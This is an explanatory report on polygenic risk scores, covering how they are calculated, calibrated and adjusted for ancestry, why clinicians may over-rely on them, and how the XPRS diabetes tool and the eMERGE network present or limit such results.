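# Keeping clinicians from over-relying on polygenic risk tools: risk presentation, limits on use, and how they are tested

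## Polygenic risk scores, calibration and automation bias

A polygenic risk score estimates a person's inherited susceptibility to a disease from many common genetic variants. Each variant alone changes the risk very little, unlike a single powerful mutation such as one in the breast cancer gene BRCA1. By 2022 researchers had published more than 900 scores for some 300 diseases. Companies already sell some of them, and health systems in Britain and the United States are trying out others with patients. Schumacher, Nöthen and Heilmann-Heimbach (2026) argue in *Polygenic risk scores in clinical applications* that the scores have real promise, but acknowledge that enthusiasm has in some instances outpaced the evidence.

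A doctor may give a polygenic risk score too much weight, and prescribe a drug or skip an investigation because of a score with little evidence to support it for that particular patient. Developers and regulators have tried to prevent this by changing how reports present risk, stating limits on use, and building software that withholds some results. Whether these measures can work depends a good deal on what the score is and how it can be wrong.

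### From DNA to a percentile

Polygenic risk scores are built from genome-wide association studies, which compare people with and without a disease at a very large number of positions in the genome where individuals commonly differ by one DNA letter. For each position, researchers estimate the variant's effect size, which is how much each copy of one version of the letter shifts the odds of disease. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so simply adding up their effects would count the same signal several times. As Hingorani (2025) explains in *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, score builders therefore drop or down-weight near-duplicates. The final score includes anything from a few hundred to a few million variants.

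The score itself is a weighted sum:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and β is its effect size, usually the natural logarithm of the odds ratio per copy. In an invented score with three variants, each copy of A multiplies the odds of disease by 1.20, each copy of B by 1.10, and each copy of C, which is protective, by 0.90. The β values are 0.182, 0.095 and −0.105. A person with two copies of A, one of B and one of C scores 2 × 0.182 + 0.095 − 0.105 = 0.354. That person's odds of disease are e^0.354, or about 1.43, times those of someone who carries none of the three.

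A doctor cannot interpret a score of 0.354 on its own, so a laboratory compares it with the scores of a reference population. Suppose that population has a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.16. The person's score is then 1.15 standard deviations above the mean, which on a bell curve is about the 87th percentile. A bell curve fits this example only loosely because a three-variant score can take only a few values, but real scores use many variants and follow the curve closely. Someone at the 87th percentile has a higher score than 87 in 100 people in the reference population, which is different from having an 87% chance of developing the disease.

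### From a percentile to an absolute risk

Converting the rank into a chance of illness requires two more facts: how well the score separates future patients from everyone else, and how common the disease is among people of the patient's age. Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues (2023) worked this through in *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification*, using published performance figures for 926 scores. For a typical coronary heart disease score, people who later fall ill score on average only 0.48 standard deviations higher than people who stay well. The ratio between the heights of the two groups' bell curves at a given score is how many times more common that score is among future patients. If the curves have equal width, this ratio is exp(0.48z − 0.48²/2), where z is the person's distance from the healthy group's mean in standard deviations. At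 the 97.5th percentile, z is 1.96 and the ratio is about 2.3.

Multiplying the background odds by this ratio gives the person's odds. At age 50, the background odds of developing coronary disease within ten years are 1:19, a risk of 5%, and a person at the 97.5th percentile has odds of about 1:8, a risk of 11%. At age 40, the background odds are 1:55, and the same percentile gives odds of 1:24, a risk of 4%. The person's DNA and percentile are the same at both ages, but the ten-year risk is almost three times as high at 50.

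Both patients could truthfully be told that they have "twice the risk", or slightly more. That is a relative risk, and it leaves out the absolute risk, which a treatment decision depends on. Doubling a 1% risk adds one case per 100 people, while doubling a 10% risk adds ten. Schumacher and colleagues report that people tend to find relative risks more alarming than the absolute numbers warrant. They also report that the International Common Disease Alliance's task force and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommend presenting absolute risks over a defined period.

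What a percentile means depends on other factors besides age, including which mutations a woman carries. In a study by the testing company Myriad Genetics, described in the same review, the risk of breast cancer by age 80 among women with a CHEK2 mutation ranged from 6.6% in the lowest 1% of polygenic scores to 70.6% in the highest 1%. Among women with a BRCA1 mutation, it ranged from 53.1% to 91.5%. A low score is therefore good news for a CHEK2 carrier but still leaves a BRCA1 carrier with a risk above 50%.

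Graphs can mislead in much the same way as relative risks. Hingorani redrew a published chart that plotted the risk of coronary disease against the percentile of a 2023 score. In the original, the line bends sharply upward above the 95th percentile, which suggests a distinct high-risk group. When he plotted risk on a doubling scale and the score in standard deviations, the bend vanished. Each equal increase in the score raises risk by the same proportion, with no threshold, so any cutoff between "high" and "average" risk is a choice.

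### Calibration and discrimination

Risk predictions are judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. If predictions are well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 people given a 10% risk will develop the disease. Discrimination is how well the predictions separate people who will develop the disease from those who will not. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who will develop the disease has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who will not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

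A hypothetical population of 1,000 people shows how the two can differ. In a high-risk group of 200, 60 people will fall ill (30%). Among the remaining 800, 40 will fall ill (5%). The overall risk is therefore 10%.

| Tool | Risk given to the 200 | Risk given to the 800 | Calibration | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10% | 10% | Good | 0.50 |
| Doubled | 60% | 10% | Poor | 0.72 |
| Accurate | 30% | 5% | Good | 0.72 |

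The flat tool is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives everyone the average risk. The doubled tool ranks people exactly as well as the accurate one, but every risk it gives is double the true risk. Suppose a clinic offers statins to people with a ten-year risk of 10% or more, a cut-off that appears in guidelines. With the doubled tool, all 1,000 people qualify, although 800 of them have a true risk of 5%. The AUC doesn't detect this error because it measures only ranking. Poor calibration can be corrected, since local data on who fell ill would show that the doubled tool's risks need halving, but rescaling can't make the flat tool distinguish between people.

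Polygenic scores are weak at distinguishing people who will develop a disease from those who won't. The typical score in Hingorani's analysis has an AUC of about 0.62. With the cut-off set so that 5% of people who stay well get a false alarm, it picks up 11% of those who later fall ill. A good screening test would pick up 80%. Proponents reply that nobody should use a score alone, and that it is valuable as an addition to age, blood pressure and the other usual risk factors. Hingorani responds that a weak predictor remains weak when combined with other factors. On one set of published data, a health service would have to genotype 5,882 people to prevent one additional heart attack or stroke.

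That figure assumes testing everybody, and the scores seem more useful for patients whose treatment decision is already close. Schumacher and colleagues cite British data on 4,817 people just below the usual threshold for statins. The 23% with high polygenic scores had cardiovascular events at a rate above 8% over ten years, high enough to have justified treatment. The disagreement is therefore largely about whom to test. Neither side's data support treating a score as conclusive for an individual patient.

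### Why accuracy falls in some populations

More than 90% of the participants in genome-wide association studies have had European ancestry, which can make polygenic scores less accurate in other populations. A variant in a score is often only a marker that lies close to the variant affecting the disease, and in the population studied the two are usually inherited together. In a population with a different history they may not be, and the marker then still adds its weight to the score while carrying little information about risk. The studies may also have missed variants that have large effects in other populations but are too rare in Europeans to detect. Effects can also differ in size between populations, because genes interact with one another and with the environment.

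Polygenic scores can be much less accurate outside the population that supplied the data. *Ancestry, race and ethnicity* summarises an older comparison by Martin and colleagues of 17 bodily and blood measurements, in which predictions were 2.5-fold less accurate in East Asian populations than in European ones and 4.9-fold less accurate in African populations. PHG Foundation's *The polygenic score paradox* describes another comparison, in which a score for body mass index explained 17.6% of the variation among Europeans and 2.2% among rural Ugandans. Broad population labels do not show where accuracy starts to fall, because it declines with genetic distance from the source population and can vary within a single continental group, including Europeans.

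Weaker discrimination is one problem, and shifts in the average score between populations are another. Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* that these shifts may have nothing to do with true differences in risk. A typical score in one population can therefore fall at a high percentile in another. Reisberg, Iljasenko and colleagues (2017) showed in *Comparing distributions of polygenic risk scores* that cut-offs for diabetes and heart disease scores do not carry over from one population to another, and that placing a person in the wrong population makes the estimate systematically wrong.

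Laboratories can correct for the shift by estimating the mean and spread expected from a person's genetic ancestry, as the American research network eMERGE does in its reports to patients. But when Kleman and colleagues applied a standard version of this correction to a score for skin pigmentation, a highly heritable trait, it removed all the group differences, even though the trait plainly differs between populations. With a disease score, nobody can tell by looking whether the correction has removed real differences. Correction also cannot add information that the markers lack, so a corrected percentile can look ordinary even when the score barely predicts anything for that patient. For this reason, Grech and Pace (2026) argue in *Rethinking scale in AI-driven genomic medicine* that better training data and local recalibration do not remove the need to validate a score in the population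 where doctors will use it.

### Equally good scores, different patients

Even within a well-studied population, the choice of score can determine who counts as high-risk. Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Performance and Agreement of Coronary Heart Disease Polygenic Risk Scores*, calculated 48 heart disease scores for 171,095 participants in All of Us, a large American research programme. Across the whole group, 46 of the scores had practically the same calibration and discrimination, but the scores often disagreed about individuals. One participant in five was in the top 5% of risk on at least one score and in the bottom 5% on another. The intraclass correlation was 0.373, where 1 would mean the scores agreed about every person and a value close to 0 would mean they agreed no better than chance.

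The one-in-five figure needs careful interpretation because 46 scores give each person many chances to land at an extreme, while a real patient usually receives one result. The correlation is a fairer summary, and it is still poor.

A score with an AUC near 0.6 captures a modest part of inherited risk along with a good deal of error, so two scores can make the same number of mistakes but about different people. How closely scores agree depends largely on their source data. In *Benchmarking Alzheimer's disease prediction*, a 2025 comparison of methods, two versions of a score built from the same association study correlated above 0.90, while scores built from different studies correlated as weakly as 0.22.

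*Advancing Clinical Implementation of Cardiovascular Polygenic Risk Scores Through Patient-Level Robustness Assessment*, a 2026 analysis of 4,137 people, compared 16 equivalent scores and found little evidence that each picks up something real that the others miss. Nearly all the predictive power came from what the scores had in common, and they disagreed about as much as chance would produce. Disagreements remained when the researchers added ordinary clinical factors by combining each score with a standard European risk calculator for older people. Under these combinations, 54.6% of participants were classed as low-risk by one and high-risk by another.

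### Why a doctor cannot easily check the result

Most polygenic scores are ordinary statistical models, calculated with the sum shown above. Here, "AI tool" also covers the software built around them, which may combine a score with medical records, explain it in words or pictures, or recommend what to do next. A sophisticated explanation does not improve a poorly validated score.

A radiologist who doubts an AI system's reading of a chest X-ray can look at the image, but a GP who doubts a polygenic score has nothing comparable to check. Blood pressure, cholesterol and family history all affect the estimate of a patient's risk, but a normal cholesterol reading does not refute a high genetic score, because the score is meant to capture susceptibility that the reading does not show. A second score is not an independent check either, for the reasons just given.

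A practising doctor will almost never learn from experience that a polygenic tool is miscalibrated. The illness may be decades away, and one patient's outcome proves little, since a person with a predicted risk of 11% is expected to stay healthy. Suppose a GP follows 27 such patients for ten years. If the tool is right, about three will fall ill. If it has doubled every risk, one or two will. But even with a perfectly calibrated tool, nearly a fifth of such groups would have one case or none by chance.

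### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output and discount contrary evidence. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, who described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Mosier and colleagues distinguished two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor starts a patient on a statin because of a high score that has not been validated in people of that patient's ancestry. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor sees an average polygenic score for breast cancer and never asks about the patient's mother and sisters, even though the score does not cover BRCA1 mutations. Experiments on other clinical software have produced both errors.

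The difficulty of checking a polygenic score probably makes over-reliance worse. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies of automation bias and found it typically in diagnostic tasks where verifying the system's advice took a lot of mental work. Their evidence comes from other kinds of decision support, so applying it to polygenic scores is an inference, though a natural one. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that machine learning systems may also return a confident prediction of low risk for a patient unlike those in their training data. Polygenic scores share this hazard because they are weighted sums, which yield a number for any DNA sample.

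Low-risk results may deserve particular attention. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose that a low-risk output actively reassures clinicians. The usual remedy is to make clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the advice, but they propose that it fails here because nothing prompts clinicians to judge. The proposal is untested. Schumacher and colleagues find no evidence that low or average polygenic results falsely reassure people or weaken their health-protective habits, but that finding concerns the people who receive the results and doesn't show whether their doctors stop investigating.

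The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following a tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, since a doctor who ignores a sound score also harms patients. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a way to measure this, in which people make a decision, see the advice, and then decide again. If the first decision was right and the advice is wrong, switching is over-reliance and not switching is correct self-reliance. If the first decision was wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct reliance and not switching is under-reliance. Counting only how often doctors agree with a tool does not distinguish these cases, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also points out.

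The scheme fits a diagnosis better than a probability, because an estimate of 11% is neither right nor wrong about one person. For a polygenic tool, "wrong" has to mean something like badly calibrated for patients of this kind, or applied to a question it cannot answer. An experimenter testing doctors must build such a fault into the case.

### Framing, usage constraints and guardrails

Three kinds of measure recur in attempts to prevent over-reliance, and they differ in how much they ask of the doctor.

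Decision-support framing presents the output as one input to a clinician's judgement and states what it means and how uncertain it is. A heart disease report for the 50-year-old at the 97.5th percentile could give a ten-year risk of 11% alongside the average of 5%. It could add that the estimate leaves out smoking and blood pressure, and that another score might place the patient differently. This framing affects how a doctor interprets the result only if the doctor reads past the headline.

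A usage constraint is a written statement of whom and what a tool is for, and what it must not be used for. For example, the label of a breast cancer score might restrict it to women over 40 of European ancestry with no known BRCA1 mutation, and forbid using it to rule out cancer in a woman with a lump. Even a precise constraint can fail if no one remembers it when a patient falls outside it.

A guardrail is a limit that the software or the workflow enforces. For example, before showing a percentile, a program could compare the patient's DNA with that of the population in which researchers validated the score, and withhold the result if the match is too poor. Doctors then could not over-rely on that result, even if they had not read the label. However, patients from groups underrepresented in the source studies would get no result, and someone would still have to decide how close the match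 must be.

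## XPRS: a diabetes risk tool reviewed before clinical use

XPRS, short for eXplainable PRS, is publicly available software that shows which genes and variants raised or lowered a person's polygenic risk score. Na Yeon Kim and Seunggeun Lee built it at Seoul National University, and their main example is a score for type 2 diabetes. While XPRS was still a prototype, a group of doctors, lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists examined how it might mislead clinicians. In their review, *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues conclude that the tool is not ready for clinical use. Many of the remedies they propose involve framing, limits on use and guardrails.

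### The software and the score

XPRS breaks down an existing polygenic score rather than producing its own. According to Kim and Lee's *XPRS* (2025), the user supplies three files: a genotype file with people's DNA data, a scoring file listing the variants in the score and their weights, and an association file listing genes that earlier genome-wide studies have linked to the disease. Everyone in a genotype file must have the same ancestry, and a single patient's file needs a reference sample of matching ancestry.

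The diabetes score comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), *The clinical relevance of a polygenic risk score for type 2 diabetes*. They derived its weights from 269,487 people in Korean and Japanese biobanks, 44,315 of whom had diabetes. They tuned it on 8,105 other Koreans and tested it on a further 5,490, whom a long-running study had re-examined every two years. Among those without diabetes at the start, people in the top tenth of scores developed it at 1.9 times the rate of people in the middle 80%. When the researchers also counted people who already had diabetes, the ratio was 2.3. It was 2.2 among 1,503 East Asian participants in UK Biobank, but that sample was small, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4.

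The score improved prediction modestly. Adding it to a model with age, sex, family history, body mass index, blood pressure, smoking and blood fats raised the C-index from 0.656 to 0.684. The C-index is a version of the AUC for studies that follow people over time and, like the AUC, it doesn't measure calibration. The researchers left out fasting glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, because doctors use both to diagnose diabetes. The comparison therefore doesn't show what the score adds to these blood tests, which clinicians can easily order. Other Korean scores are no stronger. *Risk prediction and interaction analysis using polygenic risk score* (Song, Kwak and Kim, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.658 for one of them.

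The East Asian cohorts are the training data for the diabetes score, although Beuthan and colleagues describe them as the training data for XPRS. The difference matters for any statement of limits, because someone could load a European heart disease score into the same software, and a label written for Korean diabetes patients would then be wrong.

### How XPRS divides up a score

XPRS uses Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to predictions. The players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction. An input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input is added to the model, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs.

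The order matters when inputs interact. If a model added a bonus of 0.10 for carrying both of two variants, whichever variant came second would get the whole bonus, and averaging over the two orders gives each of them 0.05. A polygenic score is a plain sum with no such bonuses. If the inputs are also independent of one another, the calculation reduces to

contribution = weight × (person's copies − average copies)

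The invented three-variant score from the previous section can serve as an example. The person scored 0.354, and the population average was about 0.17.

| Variant | Weight | Person's copies | Average copies | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.182 | 2 | 1.0 | +0.182 |
| B | 0.095 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.048 |
| C | −0.105 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.042 |

The contributions add up to 0.188, which is the distance between this person's score and the average.

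XPRS groups variants by gene because a list of a million separate contributions would be too long to be useful. It assigns each variant to nearby genes, using a default window of 200,000 DNA letters, and then uses laboratory data to link variants to genes further away. If variants A and B lie near gene X, and C lies near gene Y, gene X contributes +0.230 and gene Y contributes −0.042. But one variant can count towards several genes. If B also falls within gene Y's window, gene Y's contribution becomes +0.006, so a gene that seemed protective now seems to raise the risk slightly, even though the patient's DNA and score haven't changed. XPRS limits this double counting by merging genes that share variants into regions.

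The assumption of independence is also doubtful for neighbouring variants. When two of them carry much the same information, each one's contribution depends on how the score's builders happened to divide the weight between them. The total for a region is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one variant in it.

Kim and Lee demonstrated the software on 503 East Asian genomes from a public research collection. One person was in the top 2% for diabetes risk, and the largest contribution came from CDKAL1, a gene already linked to the disease. The person's score would have been 0.028 lower with an average contribution from CDKAL1. XPRS plots every gene's contribution, with the ten highest in red and the ten lowest in blue. The user can open a gene to see its variants.

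### What the breakdown leaves out

A breakdown of this kind shows what moved the score, but not whether the score is right. Suppose variant A has no effect on disease in the patient's population, so its correct weight there is zero. The breakdown would still rank A first, at +0.182, and the contributions would still add up to the score, because XPRS calculates them from the faulty weight used in the score. The breakdown would also look the same if a later step wrongly doubled every patient's absolute risk.

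A doctor also can't tell from the figure of 0.028 how much CDKAL1 adds to the chance of diabetes, because the figure is on the score's own scale. It doesn't help the doctor choose a treatment either. After a high score, Beuthan and colleagues envisage more frequent glucose tests, a lifestyle programme or earlier drug treatment, and none of these depends on which gene ranks first.

Kim and Lee argue that the score needs explaining because it combines so many variants that it gives no clue to what is driving it. They say that identifying the main contributors makes predictions more reliable, strengthens users' trust and helps clinicians talk to patients. The first claim is hard to accept because the breakdown doesn't change the prediction. Stronger trust is a benefit only if it is warranted, which the breakdown cannot establish. The claim about communication is more plausible, but the demonstration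 involved no clinicians, so it could not show whether the breakdown helps in consultations.

Beuthan and colleagues make much the same reply. They think it is reasonable to hope for better communication, but point out that nobody has tested whether XPRS helps clinicians explain a polygenic score. A chart of gene contributions may be technically correct but useless to a doctor with little time, or alarming to a patient. They recommend separate explanations for clinicians and patients, and propose a user study to measure understanding, confidence and the quality of decisions. Experiments on other clinical software have tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance.

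### Who reviewed it, and how

The reviewers used Z-Inspection, a procedure for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy in a particular setting. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission portal, describes three phases. First, a team of experts from different fields agrees on the scope. The team then works through scenarios describing who would use the system and how, looking for ethical, technical and legal problems. Finally, it makes recommendations based on the problems it found.

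Seven people reviewed XPRS for ethical, legal and human rights concerns, five for medical concerns and two for technical concerns. The three groups worked separately to avoid influencing one another. Each group described its concerns in its own words, then matched them to the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which include human oversight, technical robustness and transparency.

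Both of the tool's developers sat in the medical group, and a third member, the nephrologist Haekyung Lee, had helped to develop the diabetes score, so the review was not an independent audit. Co-design includes developers on purpose, so that they can change the tool in response. Their involvement could have softened the criticism, so it is more telling that they put their names to an unfavourable verdict.

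The technical group placed XPRS at level 5 to 6 on the technology readiness scale, where level 9 is a system proven in actual use, and therefore judged it not ready for the clinic. This assessment is expert judgement based on documents and discussion. The reviewers did not measure any clinician's behaviour, so their warnings about over-reliance are predictions.

### The concerns and the proposed remedies

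The medical group's first concern was that nobody had defined the tool's clinical role. The review describes the system as mainly for population screening, but also presents a scenario in which a doctor uses it to explain one patient's risk and recommend earlier drug treatment. These uses need different evidence, because the case for screening depends on how many future cases the score would find, while a decision about drugs requires an absolute risk to compare with a treatment threshold. The group's remedy was to consult endocrinologists and primary care doctors and write down who would use the tool, when in a patient's care and for which decisions.

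The group was also concerned about over-reliance on unvalidated predictions, which it linked to automation bias. A clinician who sees a single risk estimate with no sign of its limits may treat it as a diagnosis or a reason to act. The group recommended showing calibrated probabilities instead of yes-or-no outputs, along with a statement of uncertainty and clear "do not use for" lines. It considered these as important for safety as the score's accuracy. Clinicians would also have to remain free to override the result.

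These proposals are sensible, but some involve much more than redesigning a screen. XPRS shows where a person's score falls in a population, and converting this into an absolute risk would require building and testing a new model. Showing a margin of error can also give false comfort, because one calculated from Korean data describes the uncertainty for similar people and could look narrow even for a patient from a population in which the score barely works.

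The reviewers separately raised this problem of population scope and suggested wider margins of error for patients unlike the training population, comparisons with similar groups, and caveats for people from isolated populations. However, nobody can say how much wider a margin should be without data from the population concerned. The reviewers also recommended reporting performance for each subgroup and repeating the tests in routine care, which would be slower but would supply those data. This would also address the related worry that people who join biobanks have better access to health care than many patients.

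Factors other than ancestry also affect how well polygenic scores perform. *Polygenic risk score for type 2 diabetes shows context-dependent effects across populations*, a 2025 study of a different diabetes score in more than 880,000 people, found that the score performed better in people who were younger, male, free of hypertension and not overweight. It was therefore less informative for older, heavier or hypertensive patients, in whom doctors have most reason to worry about diabetes.

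Two further medical concerns were the complexity of the genetic charts and the amount of DNA data the system uses. The group proposed adding other risk factors to the charts, such as body mass index, smoking, diet and medication, which would also remind clinicians that genes are one influence among several. It also proposed testing whether a score with fewer variants would predict nearly as well, to reduce the data needed.

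The technical group made five requests:

- explanations suited to the person reading them
- a confidence level with every prediction, and a warning when a patient falls outside the range of the training data
- a way for doctors to send feedback
- an automatic alert, and suspension of the tool, if accuracy drops below a medically acceptable level
- a maintenance plan

The alert would be hard to build for a disease that develops slowly. If the tool predicts diabetes over ten years, its developers cannot fully check today's predictions until ten years have passed. They could detect a change in the kind of patients doctors are testing, or a fault in the data processing, sooner than that. Feedback from doctors could show that a chart is confusing, but it would rarely reveal that a score is wrong.

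The out-of-range warning is more practical, though the group recognised that people start to ignore frequent warnings and that rare ones leave risks hidden. The group also called for a clear definition of "outside", but its own wording would trigger the warning only when a patient is completely outside the range of the training population. Accuracy declines gradually with genetic distance, so many patients for whom the score works poorly would get no warning.

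### What a label for this tool might look like

The reviewers recommended a statement of intended use and "do not use for" lines but did not draft them. The illustrative text below is based on the published evidence for the diabetes score and was not written by the developers, the reviewers or a regulator.

> *Intended use.* This score is for research with Korean adults aged 40 or over who do not have diabetes. It compares a person's inherited susceptibility to type 2 diabetes with that of a Korean reference population. Doctors may consider it alongside blood glucose, weight, age and family history when discussing how often to repeat glucose tests. No study has shown that this use improves patients' health.
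>
> *Do not use this score to:*
>
> - diagnose diabetes or rule it out
> - replace a glucose or HbA1c test
> - start, stop or refuse drug treatment
> - cancel follow-up because the score is low
> - predict complications in someone who has diabetes
> - choose a treatment according to the genes listed
> - make decisions about insurance or employment
>
> *Out-of-range warning.* This patient's DNA falls outside the range of the Korean cohort in which researchers tested this score, so the score's accuracy for this patient is unknown. Do not read the result as high, average or low risk. Assess the patient with blood glucose and the usual risk factors.

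Most of these lines are based on specific findings. In the Korean test cohort, 20 of the 549 people with the lowest scores already had diabetes when the study began, so a low score cannot rule out diabetes. Kim and colleagues found no significant association between the score and later complications such as heart and kidney disease. The line on insurance and employment was included because the reviewers considered the risk of such misuse high.

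The label does not give a ten-year risk, the figure a doctor would most want, because the published comparisons between groups do not provide a calibrated risk for an individual.

The developers would also have to choose whether to display the percentile beneath the warning, where a hurried doctor might still use it, or withhold the result, a design that researchers have tested with clinicians in another setting. Either way, they would have to decide where the range ends. A patient from Japan might get no warning under the technical group's definition, because Japanese data helped to set the score's weights. The illustrative label is stricter and could lead to a warning for the same patient, because the cohort that researchers followed for years was Korean.

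## eMERGE and ProGRESS: two ways of reporting polygenic risk

The reviewers of XPRS wanted clinicians to see calibrated probabilities instead of yes-or-no outputs. The eMERGE (Electronic Medical Records and Genomics) network, a group of ten American health care institutions, has sent reports to more than 23,000 people and their doctors. For most diseases, the main polygenic result in these reports is "high risk" or "not high risk" rather than a probability. ProGRESS, an American trial of prostate cancer screening, gives men a percentage and a picture of what it means.

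A risk category is easy to act on but hides the size of the risk. A number gives more information, but people can misread it, and its accuracy depends on the data used to calculate it. Most research on choosing between the two has involved patients, so it is indirect evidence about doctors.

### How eMERGE chose its scores

The eMERGE report covers 11 conditions, including asthma, breast cancer and type 2 diabetes. It combines polygenic scores, tests for single mutations with large effects, family history and ordinary clinical data (Linder, Allworth and colleagues, 2023, *Returning integrated genomic risk and clinical recommendations*).

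The eMERGE network began with 23 conditions, as Lennon, Kottyan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Selection, optimization and validation of ten chronic disease polygenic risk scores*. It dropped hypertension and fatty liver disease because the candidate scores predicted poorly, and Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis because they lacked data from diverse populations. It kept ten polygenic scores. Colorectal cancer stayed in the network's risk report without a polygenic score because the candidate did not perform well enough in Hispanic or African ancestry data, so only a single-gene mutation can produce a high-risk result for that disease.

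The network looked for evidence in people of European, African, Hispanic and Asian ancestry. A score counted as validated if people above the cut-off had significantly higher odds of disease than people below it in at least two of the four groups. This excluded scores with evidence from Europeans alone, but it was otherwise a low standard. An odds ratio reliably above 1 shows that a score is associated with a disease, but does not show that it can give a calibrated risk.

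Data from only two of the four groups also leave gaps. For prostate cancer, the published odds ratios are 3.67 in European men and 2.95 in African American men, with no data for Hispanic or Asian men. Linder and colleagues report that prospective participants wanted polygenic results even where validation was incomplete. That interest supports offering the test but gives doctors little reason to trust the result.

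The laboratory work is much more reliable. When the laboratory ran data from 70 specimens through its software ten times over two weeks, the scores were the same every time. A doctor can therefore be fairly confident that the score is calculated correctly, but this doesn't establish what the score means for the patient.

### Adjusting the scores for ancestry

Because average scores differ between populations, a single cut-off on the raw score would label too many people in some and too few in others. eMERGE corrects for this in six steps:

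1. The laboratory reads 1.8 million sites in a person's DNA and estimates many others by comparison with a reference panel.
2. Software calculates the raw score as a weighted sum.
3. The software places the person on a set of principal components (PCs), which are axes that summarise the main patterns of genetic difference between people. People with similar ancestry lie close together, and people with mixed ancestry lie in between.
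4. From that position, it calculates the mean and variance to expect for someone of that ancestry:

   mean = α₀ + α₁PC₁ + α₂PC₂ + …

   variance = exp(β₀ + β₁PC₁ + β₂PC₂ + …)

5. It subtracts the expected mean from the raw score and divides by the expected standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The result is the adjusted score, z.
6. It compares z with the cut-off for the disease.

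The network estimated the α and β values by fitting them to the scores of All of Us participants. The exponential in the second formula keeps the variance above zero.

In an invented example of the adjustment, three people have the same raw score, and the cut-off is the top 5% (a z-score of about 1.64).

| Person | Raw score | Expected mean | Expected standard deviation | z | Percentile | Result |
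|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 98th | High risk |
| B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 84th | Not high risk |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 93rd | Not high risk |

B's score is less unusual than A's because people of B's ancestry tend to score higher. C has the same expected mean as A, but scores vary more among people of C's ancestry. An earlier version of the method adjusted only for the mean and would have treated A and C alike. eMERGE added an adjustment for variance because the spread of some scores, such as the one for high cholesterol, differs a lot between ancestries.

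The method avoids sorting patients into ancestry groups, a step that would work badly for people of mixed descent. It also seems to work as intended. Among the first 2,500 participants, 581 (23%) had at least one high polygenic score. These 581 came from across the range of ancestries, and the number with a high score for each disease was largely as expected.

However, the "high risk" label does not mean the same thing in every population, even though it is given equally often in each. A high coronary score has an odds ratio of 2.30 in people of European ancestry and 1.68 in African Americans. A doctor with one high-scoring patient from each group sees "high risk" on both reports, although the evidence is weaker for the second. The odds ratios for each ancestry appear in a separate laboratory report attached to the main one.

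### Where eMERGE drew the line

The working group for each disease chose its own cut-off. The groups generally aimed to match a risk factor that doctors already take seriously, such as family history, or to reach an odds ratio of at least 2. The table gives five examples, with cut-offs and advice from Linder and colleagues and odds ratios from Lennon and colleagues.

| Condition | Share labelled high risk by the score | Odds ratio, European | Odds ratio, African American | Tests or next steps suggested |
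|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 2% | 4.21 | 2.55 | Fasting glucose, HbA1c |
| Chronic kidney disease | 2% | 3.60 | 2.66 | Blood creatinine, urine albumin |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3% | 2.32 | 2.19 | Electrocardiogram or rhythm monitor |
| Coronary heart disease | 5% | 2.30 | 1.68 | Blood fats, scans of the heart or neck arteries |
| Prostate cancer | 10% | 3.67 | 2.95 | Shared decision about early screening |

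Mayo Clinic's *Conditions Assessed*, a page from one of the participating sites, says that no standard guidelines exist for managing patients based on polygenic scores. The network therefore borrowed advice from guidelines for other risks of similar size and revised it over eight months using doctors' comments. Most of the advice is about healthy living and further tests, so a doctor who follows it unnecessarily will usually do limited harm.

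But a weakness of the borrowing is that most eMERGE results give only the label, which is the same at 40 as at 50. The case for a test or a drug depends on the patient's absolute risk, which can change greatly with age.

Breast cancer and coronary disease are exceptions. For breast cancer, the network uses the CanRisk web tool to run BOADICEA, a model that combines the polygenic score with family history and other factors. A woman is labeled high-risk if her lifetime risk is 25% or more, and the report gives the figure.

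For coronary disease, the label depends on genes and family history, but the report for a patient with a high genetic result also gives a ten-year risk from a standard American equation, with and without the polygenic score. This is a good way to present the score because it shows doctors how much the score changes the standard estimate. But as Mayo Clinic's *Clinical Risk* explains, the equation is not valid for people under 40, so a 35-year-old can have a "high risk" label without a valid ten-year figure.

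### How many future cases fall outside the label

Hingorani criticises eMERGE for giving no absolute risk for most conditions and for using cut-offs that miss most future cases. In his account, the 10% of men labelled high risk for prostate cancer have four times the risk of the other 90%. A simple calculation for 1,000 men shows why this does not make the test powerful. It assumes that men without the label have a 5% chance of developing prostate cancer over some period.

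| Group | Men | Risk | Future cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Not high risk | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 6.5% | 65 |

Only 20 of the 65 future cases (31%) are in the high-risk group. The other 45 (69%) are among men without the label, who each have a lower risk but are nine times as numerous. Of the 100 men with the label, 80 do not develop the disease over the period.

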